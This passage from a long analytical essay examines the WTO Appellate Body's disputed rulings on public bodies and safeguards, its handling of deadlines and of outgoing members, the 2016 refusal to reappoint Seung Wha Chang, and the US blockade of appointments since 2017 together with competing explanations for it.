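Other governments were divided before the ruling. The Appellate Body recorded Brazil's objection that a test based on ownership could make a listed company public one day and private the next as its shares changed hands. India wanted proof that the state actually exercised its power. Canada supported the panel. The European Union thought China's definition was too rigid but did not consider ownership or control decisive in every case.

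According to USTR, seven other members, including the European Union, Canada, Japan and Mexico, joined the United States in raising concerns about the ruling when the DSB adopted it. Three officials from the Uruguay Round subsidy negotiations, including the chairman, called its reasoning "internally contradictory" in a 2012 article. Their view is evidence that the authority test surprised people who had worked on the text, but it cannot show what every government understood the words to mean in 1994.

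### The 2019 ruling and its dissent

China also brought a broader case, DS437, over duties from 17 investigations Commerce opened between 2007 and 2012, according to the Appellate Body's report in the original dispute. According to USTR's *Countervailing Duty Measures on Certain Products from China*, China's targets included an alleged "rebuttable presumption" that majority state ownership was enough to make a company a public body. After the United States lost parts of the case, Commerce made new findings, and China challenged those too.

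China now argued for a still narrower test, under which Commerce would have to connect the particular sale or loan to a government function. The majority rejected this and said that the inquiry concerns the entity and its relationship with the government, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. The WTO Appellate Body's 2019 report shows that all three members hearing the appeal rejected China's definition, and that China's claims about public bodies failed. Commerce had thus successfully defended its findings under the test that the United States called unworkable.

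One of the three nevertheless wrote separately that the test itself was wrong. The dissenter accepted that an entity with governmental authority is a public body but denied that this is the only kind. The dissenter proposed that an entity may also be a public body when the government "has the ability to control" it or its conduct to convey financial value, and would have left the details to national authorities. The dissenter attributed the confusion to repeated reliance on the 2011 wording, a complaint about precedent that also ran through the zeroing cases.

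Whether a government actually controlled a company, or only had the ability to, can decide a case. In *US – Pipes and Tubes (Turkey)*, a panel read the Appellate Body's rulings to mean that a government's ability to intervene in a company's key decisions was irrelevant without evidence that the government had exercised control. USTR objects that a state could then escape the rules by setting up a company, letting it behave commercially most of the time, and keeping the power to step in.

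The United States lost the 2019 appeal on the size of the benefit. In the steel example, the discount is 20 only if the proper comparison price is 100. The Subsidies Agreement refers to market conditions in the country of sale, but a dominant state supplier may have distorted prices there. In 2004 the Appellate Body had allowed authorities to use prices from outside the country in such cases, although the text contains no such rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States had itself advocated this addition, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the Appellate Body invents rules.

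In 2019 the majority held that Commerce had not adequately explained how Chinese intervention distorted the prices of the steel products at issue. The dissent responded that Commerce's analysis and evidence ran to hundreds of pages, and that the majority was in effect demanding a numerical price comparison in every case. In January 2022, WITA, a Washington association for trade professionals, reported that an arbitrator had allowed China to retaliate by up to $645 million a year, though China had asked for $2.4 billion.

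### Why Chinese state enterprises raised the stakes

Before 2011, panels had applied a control test in disputes about a Korean development bank and Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank that had invested in the aircraft maker Aerospatiale. In those cases the definition affected a few lenders. In China, state-owned companies supplied steel and other materials to exporters across many industries, and state-owned banks lent to them. Commerce's file in DS437 described five-year plans that favoured particular products and locations, government influence over board appointments, and large state firms shielded from bankruptcy. A definition that excluded such companies unless an investigator proved they had governmental authority would affect most American subsidy cases against China.

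The United States had a second grievance with the same 2011 report. When Commerce calculates dumping by a country it classes as a non-market economy, it replaces the home price with a value built from costs elsewhere. Chinese subsidies can lower the export price but not that substitute value, so the dumping margin may already include the subsidy. The Appellate Body held that adding the full countervailing duty to the dumping duty could offset one subsidy twice, and that such a duty was not in the "appropriate" amount the Subsidies Agreement requires. The economic logic is sound, but the United States objected that the text prohibits double duties only for export subsidies.

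USTR concluded that an organization "created by and for market economies" now favoured non-market ones, a grievance that is central to some accounts of the later blockade. Exporters who bought from state suppliers gained, in India and Turkey as well as China. American producers who competed with them lost, because Commerce needed more evidence before it could act, though how much they lost is less clear. *What Is a 'Public Body' for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, casts doubt on whether the 2011 test narrowed the subsidy rules in substance, and China's failure on this point in 2019 supports that doubt. The test did make the outcome of an investigation harder to predict.

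### A condition that one agreement keeps and another omits

A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota against a surge of imports that seriously injures a domestic industry. Unlike other trade remedies, it does not require that the exporters dumped goods or received a subsidy. Article XIX of the GATT allows a safeguard when imports surge "as a result of unforeseen developments" and of the importing country's trade commitments. This wording ties relief to cases where a government cut a tariff and then faced a surge it had not expected.

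The Safeguards Agreement requires a government to investigate, publish a report and show that increased imports are causing or threatening serious injury. It does not require the government to show unforeseen developments. When the European Community challenged Argentine duties on footwear and Korean quotas on dairy products, the panels therefore saw no separate need for the two governments to show them.

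In *Argentina – Footwear* and *Korea – Dairy*, both decided in December 1999, the Appellate Body disagreed. The WTO's members had adopted the old GATT article and the new agreement as parts of one treaty. Article 1 of the Safeguards Agreement defines safeguards as the measures "provided for in Article XIX", and Article 11 forbids emergency action that does not conform to that article. The Appellate Body concluded that it had to give effect to both texts. As the Congressional Research Service explains, it called unforeseen developments a circumstance that a government must demonstrate "as a matter of fact", rather than an independent condition. The distinction mattered little in practice, since a government that could not demonstrate them could not lawfully impose a safeguard.

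Korea told the other members in January 2000 that the drafters could not have meant to leave an essential requirement in Article XIX and omit it from the Safeguards Agreement, which was supposed to be the final statement of the rules. The drafting history gives this argument some support. A scholar whom USTR quotes found that an early draft of the agreement contained the "unforeseen developments" clause, and that by mid-1990 the clause was gone while other conditions from Article XIX remained almost word for word.

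The Appellate Body's reading was the better one on this point, because omitting a clause from a new agreement does not repeal it in an older one that stays in force. The WTO agreements provide that the newer text prevails where the two conflict, but a government can satisfy both by showing unforeseen developments along with the other requirements. If the Appellate Body had sided with Korea, it would have struck words from a treaty the members had just readopted.

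In the double duties case, the United States argued that an earlier subsidies code had restricted double duties on non-market economies, and that the negotiators of the Subsidies Agreement dropped the restriction. The Appellate Body gave that omission no weight either. But the American argument from omission was much stronger than Korea's was for safeguards, because the earlier subsidies code was no longer in force, while Article XIX still was.

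### What governments then had to prove

The Appellate Body went further in *US – Lamb* (2001), a complaint by Australia and New Zealand. It held that a government must demonstrate unforeseen developments before it applies a safeguard, and must do so in the same published report as its injury findings. It acknowledged that Article XIX gives "no express guidance" on when, where or how to do this. It reasoned that a condition for acting has to be met before the action, and that the two agreements are logically connected.

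USTR's objection is stronger here than its objection to the 1999 rulings. Article XIX mentions neither investigating authorities nor published reports. Governments usually adopt a measure first and defend it if another member complains, and the complainant has to make its case. Under *US – Lamb*, a government could face an import surge that nobody foresaw and still lose because its report did not say so. The Appellate Body's rule made safeguards easier for other governments to check, but it was a procedural requirement that the Appellate Body created itself.

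A second line of rulings concerned the cause of the injury. The Safeguards Agreement says that a government must not attribute injury caused by other factors to imports. In *US – Wheat Gluten* (2000), the Appellate Body held that investigators must separate the effects of imports from those of other factors, such as falling demand, before deciding whether imports caused serious injury. USTR calls this an added duty and fears that it requires mathematical precision. Yet it is hard to see how investigators could avoid blaming imports for the effects of falling demand without distinguishing the two in some way. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States did not object to this finding at the time.

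The dispute over American steel involved all these requirements. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on a range of steel products, and the European Community, China and six other members complained. The US International Trade Commission had cited financial crises in Asia and the former Soviet Union, along with a strong dollar, as unforeseen developments. The Appellate Body held in November 2003 that the Commission had not explained how these developments increased imports of each product that the tariffs covered. *WTO Cases Brought by China against the United States* (2019), a list compiled by the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, records that the United States ended the measures the following month.

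By USTR's count in early 2020, every safeguard challenged at the WTO had broken the rules except an American duty on Chinese tyres, imposed under a special provision in China's terms of entry. The count does not prove that lawful safeguards were impossible, because complainants choose which measures to challenge and governments also lost on grounds other than unforeseen developments. Still, a government advising its steel industry after 2003 had little reason to expect that a contested safeguard would survive. Foreign exporters and their domestic customers gained at the expense of industries seeking temporary relief from fairly priced imports.

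### Whether the negotiators could have been clearer

The drafters of the Subsidies Agreement could have defined "public body" using wording from one of its annexes. As the European Union pointed out in DS379, items (j) and (k) of that annex treat government control as a separate criterion. Item (k) covers special institutions that governments control or that act under governments' authority, which are almost exactly the two tests that the parties later disputed. A sentence choosing either test or both would have settled the question.

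The negotiators most likely left out such a sentence because they wanted different things. The Appellate Body described the agreement as a "delicate balance" between members that sought tighter rules on subsidies and those that sought tighter rules on countervailing duties. A broad definition of "public body" served the first group and a narrow one the second, so leaving the term undefined allowed both to sign. This is an inference, and the negotiators may also have failed to foresee the problem, because China did not join the WTO until 2001. China's terms of entry did address the use of outside prices to measure its subsidies, which shows that members could bargain over the problem once they saw it.

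For safeguards, an even simpler fix was available: one sentence saying that a government need not show unforeseen developments. The 1990 deletion shows that negotiators considered the clause, but not whether they agreed to abolish it or merely failed to agree on repeating it. Opponents of the clause had removed it from the new text but not from the old one, so the Appellate Body had to decide which fact mattered more.

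After the rulings, governments could easily draft clearer wording, but getting it adopted was hard. In January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the European Union and Japan declared that an entity need not possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority to be a public body. This answered the question the negotiators had left open, but the declaration did not bind China, which had won the 2011 case and had no reason to agree.

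## Advisory opinions, deadlines and the refusal to reappoint Seung Wha Chang

The United States also objected to how the Appellate Body ran itself. These complaints concerned the DSU, which sets the limits of the Appellate Body's powers. The Appellate Body had an interest in how it interpreted those limits, and no higher court could correct it. In May 2016 the United States acted on these complaints by refusing a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a Korean trade law expert.

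### Rulings on points that could not change the outcome

Under Article 3.7 of the DSU, the aim of dispute settlement is "to secure a positive solution to a dispute". In *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), the Appellate Body itself concluded that the DSU did not encourage panels or the Appellate Body to "make law" outside a particular dispute. It added that a panel need only decide the claims necessary to resolve the dispute. The United States uses the term "advisory opinion" for a ruling that goes further.

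Its main example is *Argentina – Financial Services* (DS453, 2016). Panama complained that Argentina discriminated against financial services from countries that did not cooperate on tax transparency. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), discrimination can exist only between services or suppliers that are "like", meaning roughly comparable. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding of likeness and noted that this made the panel's other findings moot, but it still reviewed several of them. By the American count, this review took up 46 pages, more than two-thirds of the Appellate Body's analysis. The Appellate Body explained that Panama had appealed these points, that they were questions of law, and that several had "implications for the interpretation of provisions of the GATS".

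USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) objects to advisory opinions because a panel's task is to make findings that help the DSB recommend how to bring a measure into line with the rules. On this view, a finding that cannot affect the recommendation is outside that task, and an appeal cannot enlarge that task. The United Nations Charter expressly allows the International Court of Justice to give advisory opinions, while the DSU has no such clause.

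The obvious textual reply is that Article 17.12 requires the Appellate Body to "address" each issue raised on appeal. USTR answered that a tribunal can address an issue without resolving it, and that Article 7.2 uses the same verb for panels, which routinely pass over claims they do not need to decide. This is a good argument. It is also consistent with the duty to fill gaps, because a tribunal must still resolve an unclear question when the outcome depends on it.

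The Appellate Body had a practical reason to say more, however. *The U.S. Justification for its Appellate Body Reappointment Actions* (2016), a post on a trade law blog, notes that the Appellate Body only found fault with the panel's analysis in the Panama dispute and never decided whether the services were "like". The DSU gives it no power to send a case back to the panel. Panama could therefore have brought a new complaint, and a new panel would have faced the same disputed provisions. Guidance on those provisions might have prevented a cycle of reversals and fresh complaints. The post also expresses doubt that any legal provision could force a court to decide as little as possible.

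This reply works for points that were likely to come up again between Panama and Argentina. It is a weaker justification for guiding the whole membership. The Appellate Body expected panels to follow its reasoning in later cases, so a passage that did not help resolve Panama's dispute could count against governments that had taken no part in it.

### Reports later than 90 days

According to USTR, the Appellate Body generally kept to the 90-day limit in Article 17.5 before 2011. When it needed longer, it asked the two governments to agree and recorded their agreement in its report. In 2011 it went past 90 days without asking, in China's complaint about American safeguard duties on tyres. The United States objected, even though it had won the appeal. The practice continued in a dispute over Chinese raw materials appealed the same year, when the Appellate Body gave an estimated date for its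 report that the United States calculated as 153 days after the appeal. By 2015 the United States was complaining that the parties merely received a form letter.

In its letters, the Appellate Body often blamed its delays on the complexity of the cases and a shortage of staff. *Speaking Up* recalls that the Appellate Body's members were to work part-time and did not have to live in Geneva, and that few people expected them to be busy. But governments appealed often. Lehne (2019), in *Crisis at the WTO*, counts about 140 Appellate Body reports by August 2019, against more than 250 panel reports. The workload was therefore largely the governments' own doing. The United States argued, however, that the extra time allowed the Appellate Body to write long reports full of advisory opinions.

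Article 17.5 makes no exception for workload or for the parties' consent, so the late reports broke it and the earlier practice was also irregular. In 2011, the governments in a dispute lost their say over the delay. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this loss of control may have troubled the United States more than the delay itself. Several American trade agreements let panels exceed their deadlines if the parties agree.

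The DSU does not state what happens to a late report. In June 2018 USTR asked the other members, "do the words in the WTO Agreement matter?" By September 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over ammonium nitrate, it was arguing that a late report was not an Appellate Body report under Article 17, so the rule of automatic adoption did not cover it. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the September 30, 2019, DSB Meeting* (2019) records that the United States nevertheless joined a consensus to adopt the reports, because neither party objected. If the other members had accepted the argument, a losing government could have vetoed any late report, as it could under the GATT.

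### Finishing a case after a term has ended

The DSU has no rule for an Appellate Body member whose four-year term ends during a case. It requires the Appellate Body to write its own working procedures, in consultation with the DSB's chairman and the WTO's Director-General. Under Rule 15 of those procedures, the Appellate Body may authorise former members to finish appeals they were already hearing. It must notify the DSB, and the former member counts as a member only for that appeal.

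The United States objected that only the DSB can decide who is a member. The statutes of the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court expressly let outgoing judges finish their cases, but the DSU does not. The Appellate Body replied in a 2017 note that Rule 15 had kept it working efficiently whenever its membership changed, and that many other international bodies followed the same practice. Without the rule, a new group of three might have to hear an appeal again from the beginning.

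A general power to make procedural rules can reasonably cover letting outgoing members finish their appeals, but the length of some extensions is harder to defend. In May 2018 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States in a dispute over European subsidies to Airbus. Two of the three people who decided the appeal had already reached the end of their terms, Ricardo Ramírez in June 2017 and Peter Van den Bossche in December. If the Appellate Body had met the 90-day limit, Ramírez would have finished by the end of September 2017. Because it missed the limit, a rule meant for completing unfinished work let him serve for most of another year. The remedy the United States sought was also severe. It argued that reports written by former members were invalid, which would have included the ruling in its favor over Airbus.

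### Facts and the meaning of domestic law

Governments can appeal only on questions of law, but a losing government can still challenge a panel's fact-finding by arguing that the panel breached Article 11, which requires it to assess the facts objectively. In *EC – Hormones* (1998) the Appellate Body said this argument required an "egregious error" that called the panel's good faith into question. In later cases it asked whether the panel had given a reasoned and adequate explanation, or whether its reasoning was internally inconsistent. USTR objects that the DSU contains none of these standards, and that each relaxation made it easier to second-guess a panel's findings.

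A related dispute concerned whether the Appellate Body could review a panel's reading of a national law. In the steel duty example, suppose the panel must decide whether the importing country's statute requires officials to impose the duty or only permits it. The answer may determine whether the statute itself breaks the agreement. The United States argues that the meaning of a national law is a fact, which only the panel can find, and that the Appellate Body may decide only whether a law with that meaning complies with WTO rules.

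The Appellate Body took a different view in *US – Section 211 Appropriations Act* (2002), a European complaint about an American law on trademarks linked to businesses that Cuba had confiscated. It held that it could not judge whether the law complied with WTO rules without examining the panel's reading of the law. The United States protested, even though the Appellate Body broadly agreed with that reading.

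The line between law and fact is hard to draw, and other appeal courts struggle with it too. The American position would leave a government without a remedy on appeal if a panel misread its statute, unless the mistake was serious enough to breach Article 11. But the Appellate Body applied its own view inconsistently, and in some disputes it treated the meaning of a national law as a fact and declined to review it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the problem may be inconsistency and error rather than an intention to exceed its mandate. This seems fair, although the shifting standards also gave losing governments a reason to reargue the facts on appeal.

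### How reappointment became a review of rulings

The first disputes over appointments were about nationality. In 1995 the United States and the European Union each wanted two of the seven seats, and in 2007 Taiwan delayed the appointment of a Chinese candidate, Yuejiao Zhang. Reappointment was mostly a formality. The DSB's chairman asked whether any government objected and then proposed the sitting member for a second term.

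Lehne traces the change to two Americans. Merit Janow, who served from 2003 to 2007, and Jennifer Hillman, who served from 2007 to 2011, both said they were unavailable for a second term after their own government refused to support them. According to Lehne, the United States thought that neither had supported it enough, particularly in trade remedy cases. He quotes a former US Trade Representative's complaint about American members who "bend over backwards to show their independence by ruling against the US". In Hillman's case, observers reported that USTR wanted someone who would write more dissents in trade remedy cases. Officials reportedly explained only that her reappointment did not fit the administration's plans for the institution. The evidence about motives is second-hand, but it is consistent across both cases.

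Because Hillman stepped aside, sources differ on whether to count her case. Kanth (2016), in *US body blow to DSU, creating systemic crisis*, treats her as the first sitting member to lose the job through American opposition and Chang as the second. Law360's opinion article *US Is Correct In Blocking WTO Appellate Body Appointment* (2016) says that nobody had previously blocked a sitting member who sought reappointment.

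The United States then began to question members from other countries. In 2013 it asked to interview Van den Bossche, a Belgian, before his reappointment. He apparently refused to be questioned by one government alone, so other delegations were also invited to speak to him. In 2015 Ujal Singh Bhatia of India and Thomas Graham of the United States won second terms only after answering questions at a meeting open to all delegations.

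A vacancy in 2013 caused a longer delay. David Unterhalter of South Africa completed his second term in December, and Kenya nominated James Gathii, a law professor. The United States opposed Gathii, which left the seat empty for about nine months, until the DSB chose Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing in September 2014. During that time, the Appellate Body had one fewer person to hear its growing list of appeals. Gathii had never served on the Appellate Body, so the objection could not have been to his rulings there.

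### The refusal to reappoint Chang

Chang's first term was due to end on 31 May 2016. On 12 May the United States announced that it would block a second, and on 23 May it explained why to the DSB. Raja (2016) reports in *US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB* that the United States named four Appellate Body reports on which Chang had worked. Korea replied to each objection at a meeting in June, which Raja describes in detail in *WTO members scold an isolated US over AB veto*.

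| Report | American objection | Korea's reply |
|---|---|---|
| *Argentina – Financial Services* (DS453) | It spent 46 pages on moot findings | Panama had appealed those points, and the DSU required the Appellate Body to address them |
| *India – Agricultural Products* (DS430) | It discussed a food safety provision in the abstract and raised concerns that neither party had raised on appeal | India had appealed the relationship between two paragraphs, which required reading the whole article |
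| *US – Countervailing Measures (China)* (DS437) | It rejected a party's appeal, then found a breach using an argument of its own | It left many claims undecided and relied on undisputed facts and the panel's findings for the rest |
| *US – Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Measures (China)* (DS449) | It risked replacing the American legal system's view of American law with its own | It took account of the national legal system and left the final question undecided |

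Korea's best replies relied on the United States' own earlier statements. In the Indian case, the Americans had told the panel that the three paragraphs of the article should be read together. On domestic law, they had praised an earlier ruling as a "model", and the Appellate Body was now following that ruling's approach. Korea was less convincing about DS437. The United States had objected to a legal argument that neither side had made, and Korea answered mainly by defending the Appellate Body's handling of the facts.

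The United States also complained that Chang had asked too many questions at hearings about issues not on appeal. It insisted that its decision was not based on the results of the cases. This claim has some support, since the United States had won the Indian case and was not a party to the Argentine one. But the other two cases were Chinese complaints about American trade remedies, and the Hillman and Janow episodes gave other governments reason to doubt the claim.

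### Independence against accountability

The six other Appellate Body members objected in a letter to the DSB's chairman on 18 May. *AB members challenge US over reappointment of Seung Wha Chang* (Kanth, 2016) quotes their statement, "Our reports are reports of the Appellate Body". Three members, chosen at random, decide each appeal after an intensive exchange of views with the other four, so nobody could attribute a ruling to Chang alone. The six accepted that members had no right to reappointment, but warned that linking it to particular rulings could damage trust in their impartiality. The United States replied that writing the letter was outside their role.

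All 13 living former members wrote on 31 May to demand that there be "no opening whatsoever to the prospect of political interference", as Kanth reports in *Former AB members censure US on Chang veto*. They suggested a single, longer term for every member, which would remove the problem of reappointment. Brazil similarly proposed one term of six or seven years, along with regular meetings where governments could raise concerns with the Appellate Body.

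Korea told the DSB that first-term Appellate Body members would now have to think about how powerful governments would view their rulings. Brazil said that if every government applied the same logic, the Appellate Body would become a tool of their interests. The European Union wanted reappointment to be more or less automatic. In June, 15 WTO members, including Brazil, Canada, India and Mexico, said in a joint statement that tying reappointment to specific rulings was "tantamount to interfering with the Appellate Body's deliberations".

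The United States had almost no open support, but some governments sympathised with its concerns. Colombia called the US arguments partly reasonable, and Iceland called the US concerns legitimate. Japan had no objection to Chang, but noted that the DSU did not make reappointment automatic. It thought the real problem was disagreement about the Appellate Body's role, which only the members could settle. Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. Slammed At DSB For Blocking Korean Appellate Body Reappointment* reports general agreement that the scope of the Appellate Body's authority deserved discussion.

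The United States argued first from the word "may" in the DSU's rule on reappointment, which implies that governments are free to refuse. It also argued that holding Appellate Body members accountable for views they had endorsed did not threaten independence, because trust in the body depended on its performance.

This argument is stronger because governments had few other checks on the Appellate Body. They could comment on a report when the DSB adopted it, but their comments did not change its effect. In their letter, which *Former Appellate Body Members Weigh in on the Recent U.S. Actions* (2016) reproduces, the former members noted that governments could adopt a binding interpretation but had not "seen the need" to do so. This is a poor answer to a dissatisfied government, because Lamp explains why that power was unusable. Apart from first appointments, reappointment was the only decision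 through which a single government could penalize the Appellate Body for its rulings.

But refusing reappointment was a poor way to correct a ruling. It punished one person for decisions three people had made and seven had discussed. Opinions within the Appellate Body were confidential, so the United States could not know whether Chang had argued for the passages it disliked. The refusal also left all four reports in force. An authoritative interpretation would have changed the law without removing Chang, but it would have needed broad support, whereas a single government could block his second term even if every other member thought his rulings were right.

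Chang left at the end of May, the same day Yuejiao Zhang completed her second term. In November 2016 the DSB filled both vacancies by consensus, appointing Zhao Hong of China and Hyun Chong Kim of Korea. The United States had blocked the reappointment of one Korean member and accepted another, so at that point it objected to Chang but was willing to fill his seat.

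## The blocked appointments since 2017 and the explanations for them

For a few months after the DSB filled Chang's seat in November 2016, disagreements over appointments seemed routine. In the spring of 2017, governments disagreed over whether to replace only Ricardo Ramírez, whose term ended in June, or to run one selection for both his seat and Peter Van den Bossche's, which would fall vacant in December. By the end of August, the United States was refusing to start either selection until WTO members dealt with Rule 15, which let outgoing Appellate Body members finish their appeals. It has not agreed to a selection since, and it has given additional reasons for refusing.

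### From seven members to none

Nobody dismissed an Appellate Body member. Terms ended, one member resigned, and the United States kept the DSB from finding replacements.

| Date | Departure | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez completes his second term | 6 |
| 1 August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigns to become South Korea's trade minister | 5 |
| 11 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche completes his second term | 4 |
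| 30 September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing leaves after the United States refuses him a second term | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham complete their second terms | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | Zhao Hong completes her first term | 0 |

The United States had cited Chang's own rulings, but in Servansing's case it cited its general complaints about the Appellate Body. His departure left three members, the minimum needed to hear an appeal.

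During 2019 a growing group of governments repeatedly proposed that the DSB set up a selection committee, with nominations due within 30 days and the committee's recommendations within 60, according to *U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments*, a trade-press report written when four seats were empty. The United States replied that members had not dealt with its concerns. In December it rejected a draft decision, negotiated by New Zealand's ambassador David Walker, that restated many of the limits it accused the Appellate Body of breaking. On 10 December the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals. The European Union dates the loss of a guaranteed, binding, two-stage procedure from the following day, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting, 24 October 2025* (2025).

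Joe Biden's administration, which took office in January 2021, talked more about repairing the system but refused every proposal to start selecting new members. Donald Trump's second administration has also refused them since January 2025. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) notes that American concerns had persisted across administrations. This is true, and the concerns predate the blockade, since Barack Obama's administration had refused to reappoint Chang.

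The refusals became a monthly routine. Kanth (2025), in *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty*, counted the 90th on 26 September 2025, and McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, reported the hundredth a year later. On 24 November 2026 Colombia introduced the proposal for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). More than 25 members spoke in support. The United States refused again, saying it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while members were still discussing reform.

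### The 2020 report and the 56 examples

USTR set out the American case at length in its February 2020 report. In part of the report, USTR accuses the Appellate Body of breaking the rules on its own conduct. Most of these complaints had already appeared in the arguments over Chang and Rule 15, but USTR also objected that the Appellate Body declined to make recommendations about expired measures and gave opinions on matters that belonged to other WTO bodies.

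The rest of the report criticizes six of the Appellate Body's interpretations of the trade agreements. Five concern trade remedies: the ban on zeroing, the definition of a public body, the use of outside prices to measure subsidies, the conditions for safeguards, and double duties on imports from non-market economies. The sixth concerns product regulations. USTR argued that the Appellate Body had turned a ban on discrimination into a test of whether a regulation hurt imports.

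The report is an advocate's brief, and USTR published it two months after the Appellate Body had stopped hearing appeals. That was too late to persuade the body to change course, but the report could still influence governments deciding what should replace the Appellate Body.

On 27 October 2026, a date given in USTR's *WTO remarks and mentions*, the United States told the DSB that it had now identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations. At the November meeting it called these breaches systemic and complained that nobody had acted on them. The WTO's summary of that meeting gives the number and the years, but does not name the rulings or explain how the United States counted them.

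The total of 56 examples is hard to weigh because one report can supply several. The 2011 ruling on China's state-owned suppliers would supply at least two, the authority test and the ban on double duties. If each example came from a separate report, the 56 would make up two-fifths of the Appellate Body's work, since by Lehne's figures it had issued about 140 reports by August 2019. The examples' dates are more informative than the total, because they place the start of the problem before China joined the WTO and long before Trump took office.

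### Whether one member may lawfully do this

The blockade depends on treating the veto over appointments as unlimited, despite the DSU's instruction that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise".

There is a respectable argument that a member may block appointments. The drafters removed the veto from other decisions, so they presumably meant to keep it for appointments. Article 2.4 does not require a member to give reasons, and no provision obliges an individual government to vote for any candidate.

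The argument against the blockade is that the veto is meant for rejecting particular candidates. When a member does that, as the United States did with James Gathii in 2014, the DSB can look for someone else and still meet its duty to fill the seat. Since 2017 the United States has instead prevented every selection from starting. The DSU calls for a standing tribunal of seven, and general treaty law requires governments to perform their treaties in good faith. It would be strange if a rule about how members choose judges let one member decide that there would be none.

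Colombia's group makes a version of this argument when it tells the DSB that talks on reform do not suspend the duty to fill vacancies. The United States answers that restoring the Appellate Body without reform would restore the problem. That may be a good policy reason, but it is not based on a provision that suspends the duty. The law on treaty breach does not help the United States much either. A government may sometimes suspend its own obligations when another party commits a serious breach, but the Appellate Body is not a party, and the governments asking for appointments did not write its reports.

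The better view is therefore that members may lawfully reject candidates but may not refuse indefinitely to look for any. This has made no practical difference, because an objection prevents consensus whether or not it is lawful. A government could ask a panel to rule on this, but if the United States lost, it could appeal to the Appellate Body, which its own objections have left without members.

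### Why nobody forced a vote

The 132 sponsors make up about four-fifths of the WTO's 166 members, which appears to give them more than the three-fourths needed to adopt an authoritative interpretation. An interpretation of the DSU would not need a recommendation from one of the councils that oversee the trade agreements. In principle, the sponsors could declare that Article 17.2 forbids members from blocking the start of a selection.

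WTO members could also try an ordinary vote, which Article IX:1 of the Agreement Establishing the WTO provides for when they cannot reach consensus. Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former director of the WTO's legal affairs division, raised this option early in the blockade. But under a footnote to the same article, the General Council may decide only by the DSU's consensus rule when it meets as the DSB. Supporters of a vote would have to argue that the General Council could appoint Appellate Body members in its own name, although the DSU gives that task to the DSB. The United States could argue that an interpretation was really an amendment, and amendments to the DSU require consensus too.

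These legal difficulties are serious but probably not decisive, since a determined majority could have adopted its own view of them. The stronger reasons seem to be political, though this is an inference from what governments had at stake. Every government that might vote to override the United States also has a veto that it would like to keep. India and the European Union, for example, would both have to consider what a majority might do to them on agriculture. Trump had also threatened in August 2018 to leave the WTO. And an Appellate Body appointed over American objections would have had to rule on American measures, and the United States would have been unlikely to accept its rulings. Outvoting the United States could therefore have filled the seats without resolving disputes over American measures.

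### Five explanations

Any single member could have blocked appointments at any time after 1995, so the veto cannot explain why the United States used it when it did, or why no other government has. Writers and officials have offered several reasons, and we would expect different evidence for each.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The Appellate Body really did overreach | American objections to rulings it won, similar complaints from other governments, and interest in a repair |
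| The United States lost too many trade remedy cases | Complaints concentrated on anti-dumping, subsidy and safeguard rulings |
| The United States is competing with China | Complaints that start or sharpen as China's trade grows, and that focus on rulings in its favour |
| Members could not correct rulings | Failed attempts to change the law before the blockade |
| A powerful state dislikes any binding court | Little use of the dispute system, and resistance to binding panels elsewhere |

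The explanations are compatible, and most of them hold for part of the story.

### Overreach

The United States' conduct in cases it won supports this explanation. In the disputes over Chinese tyres and its own trademark law, it objected to the Appellate Body's conduct although both rulings largely went its way, which a government that cared only about results would not have done.

The United States did not always act on principle. In October 2019, after winning the Airbus dispute, it imposed WTO-authorized tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods, although by its own argument about Rule 15 the Appellate Body's report in that dispute was invalid. It also objected selectively. In its 2020 report, it attacked the rule on outside prices that it had itself advocated.

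Other governments shared some of the complaints, as their reactions to the 2011 ruling on public bodies had shown. Matteo Fiorini, Bernard Hoekman, Petros Mavroidis and colleagues studied these views more systematically in *WTO Dispute Settlement and the Appellate Body Crisis* (2020), which combines a survey of people who work with the system with an analysis of governments' statements to the DSB. They found support for the system's basic design, but also that dissatisfaction with the Appellate Body extended beyond the United States. Such a survey cannot show that the complaints were correct, since the people who answer it have often argued, won or lost the cases in question.

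Yet hardly any of the governments that agreed the Appellate Body had overreached wanted to block appointments to it. When the DSB discussed the proposal for the 96th time in April 2026, more than 20 members, including China and the European Union, spoke in favour of filling the seats (Kanth, 2026, *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*). Overreach may explain why the United States was angry, but not why it alone was willing to go without an appeals tribunal.

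The American rejection of Walker's draft does not prove that overreach was a pretext, though it is often cited as proof. The United States argued that restating the rules would achieve little until members understood why the Appellate Body had felt free to break them. The 90-day limit supports this argument, since no restatement could be plainer than the original. The passage of time weakens the overreach explanation more. The Appellate Body has issued no rulings for years, and the United States has moved from asking for reform to doubting that it is possible. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the delegation told other members that further engagement would not be productive until they had reflected on whether they could achieve a reformed system at all.

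### Losses in trade remedy cases

The February 2020 report is the best evidence for this explanation, because five of its six complaints about interpretation concern trade remedies. Merit Janow and Jennifer Hillman had reportedly lost their government's support over trade remedies too. Robert Lighthizer, who ran USTR from 2017 to 2021 and oversaw the report, had spent much of his career as a lawyer for American steel companies.

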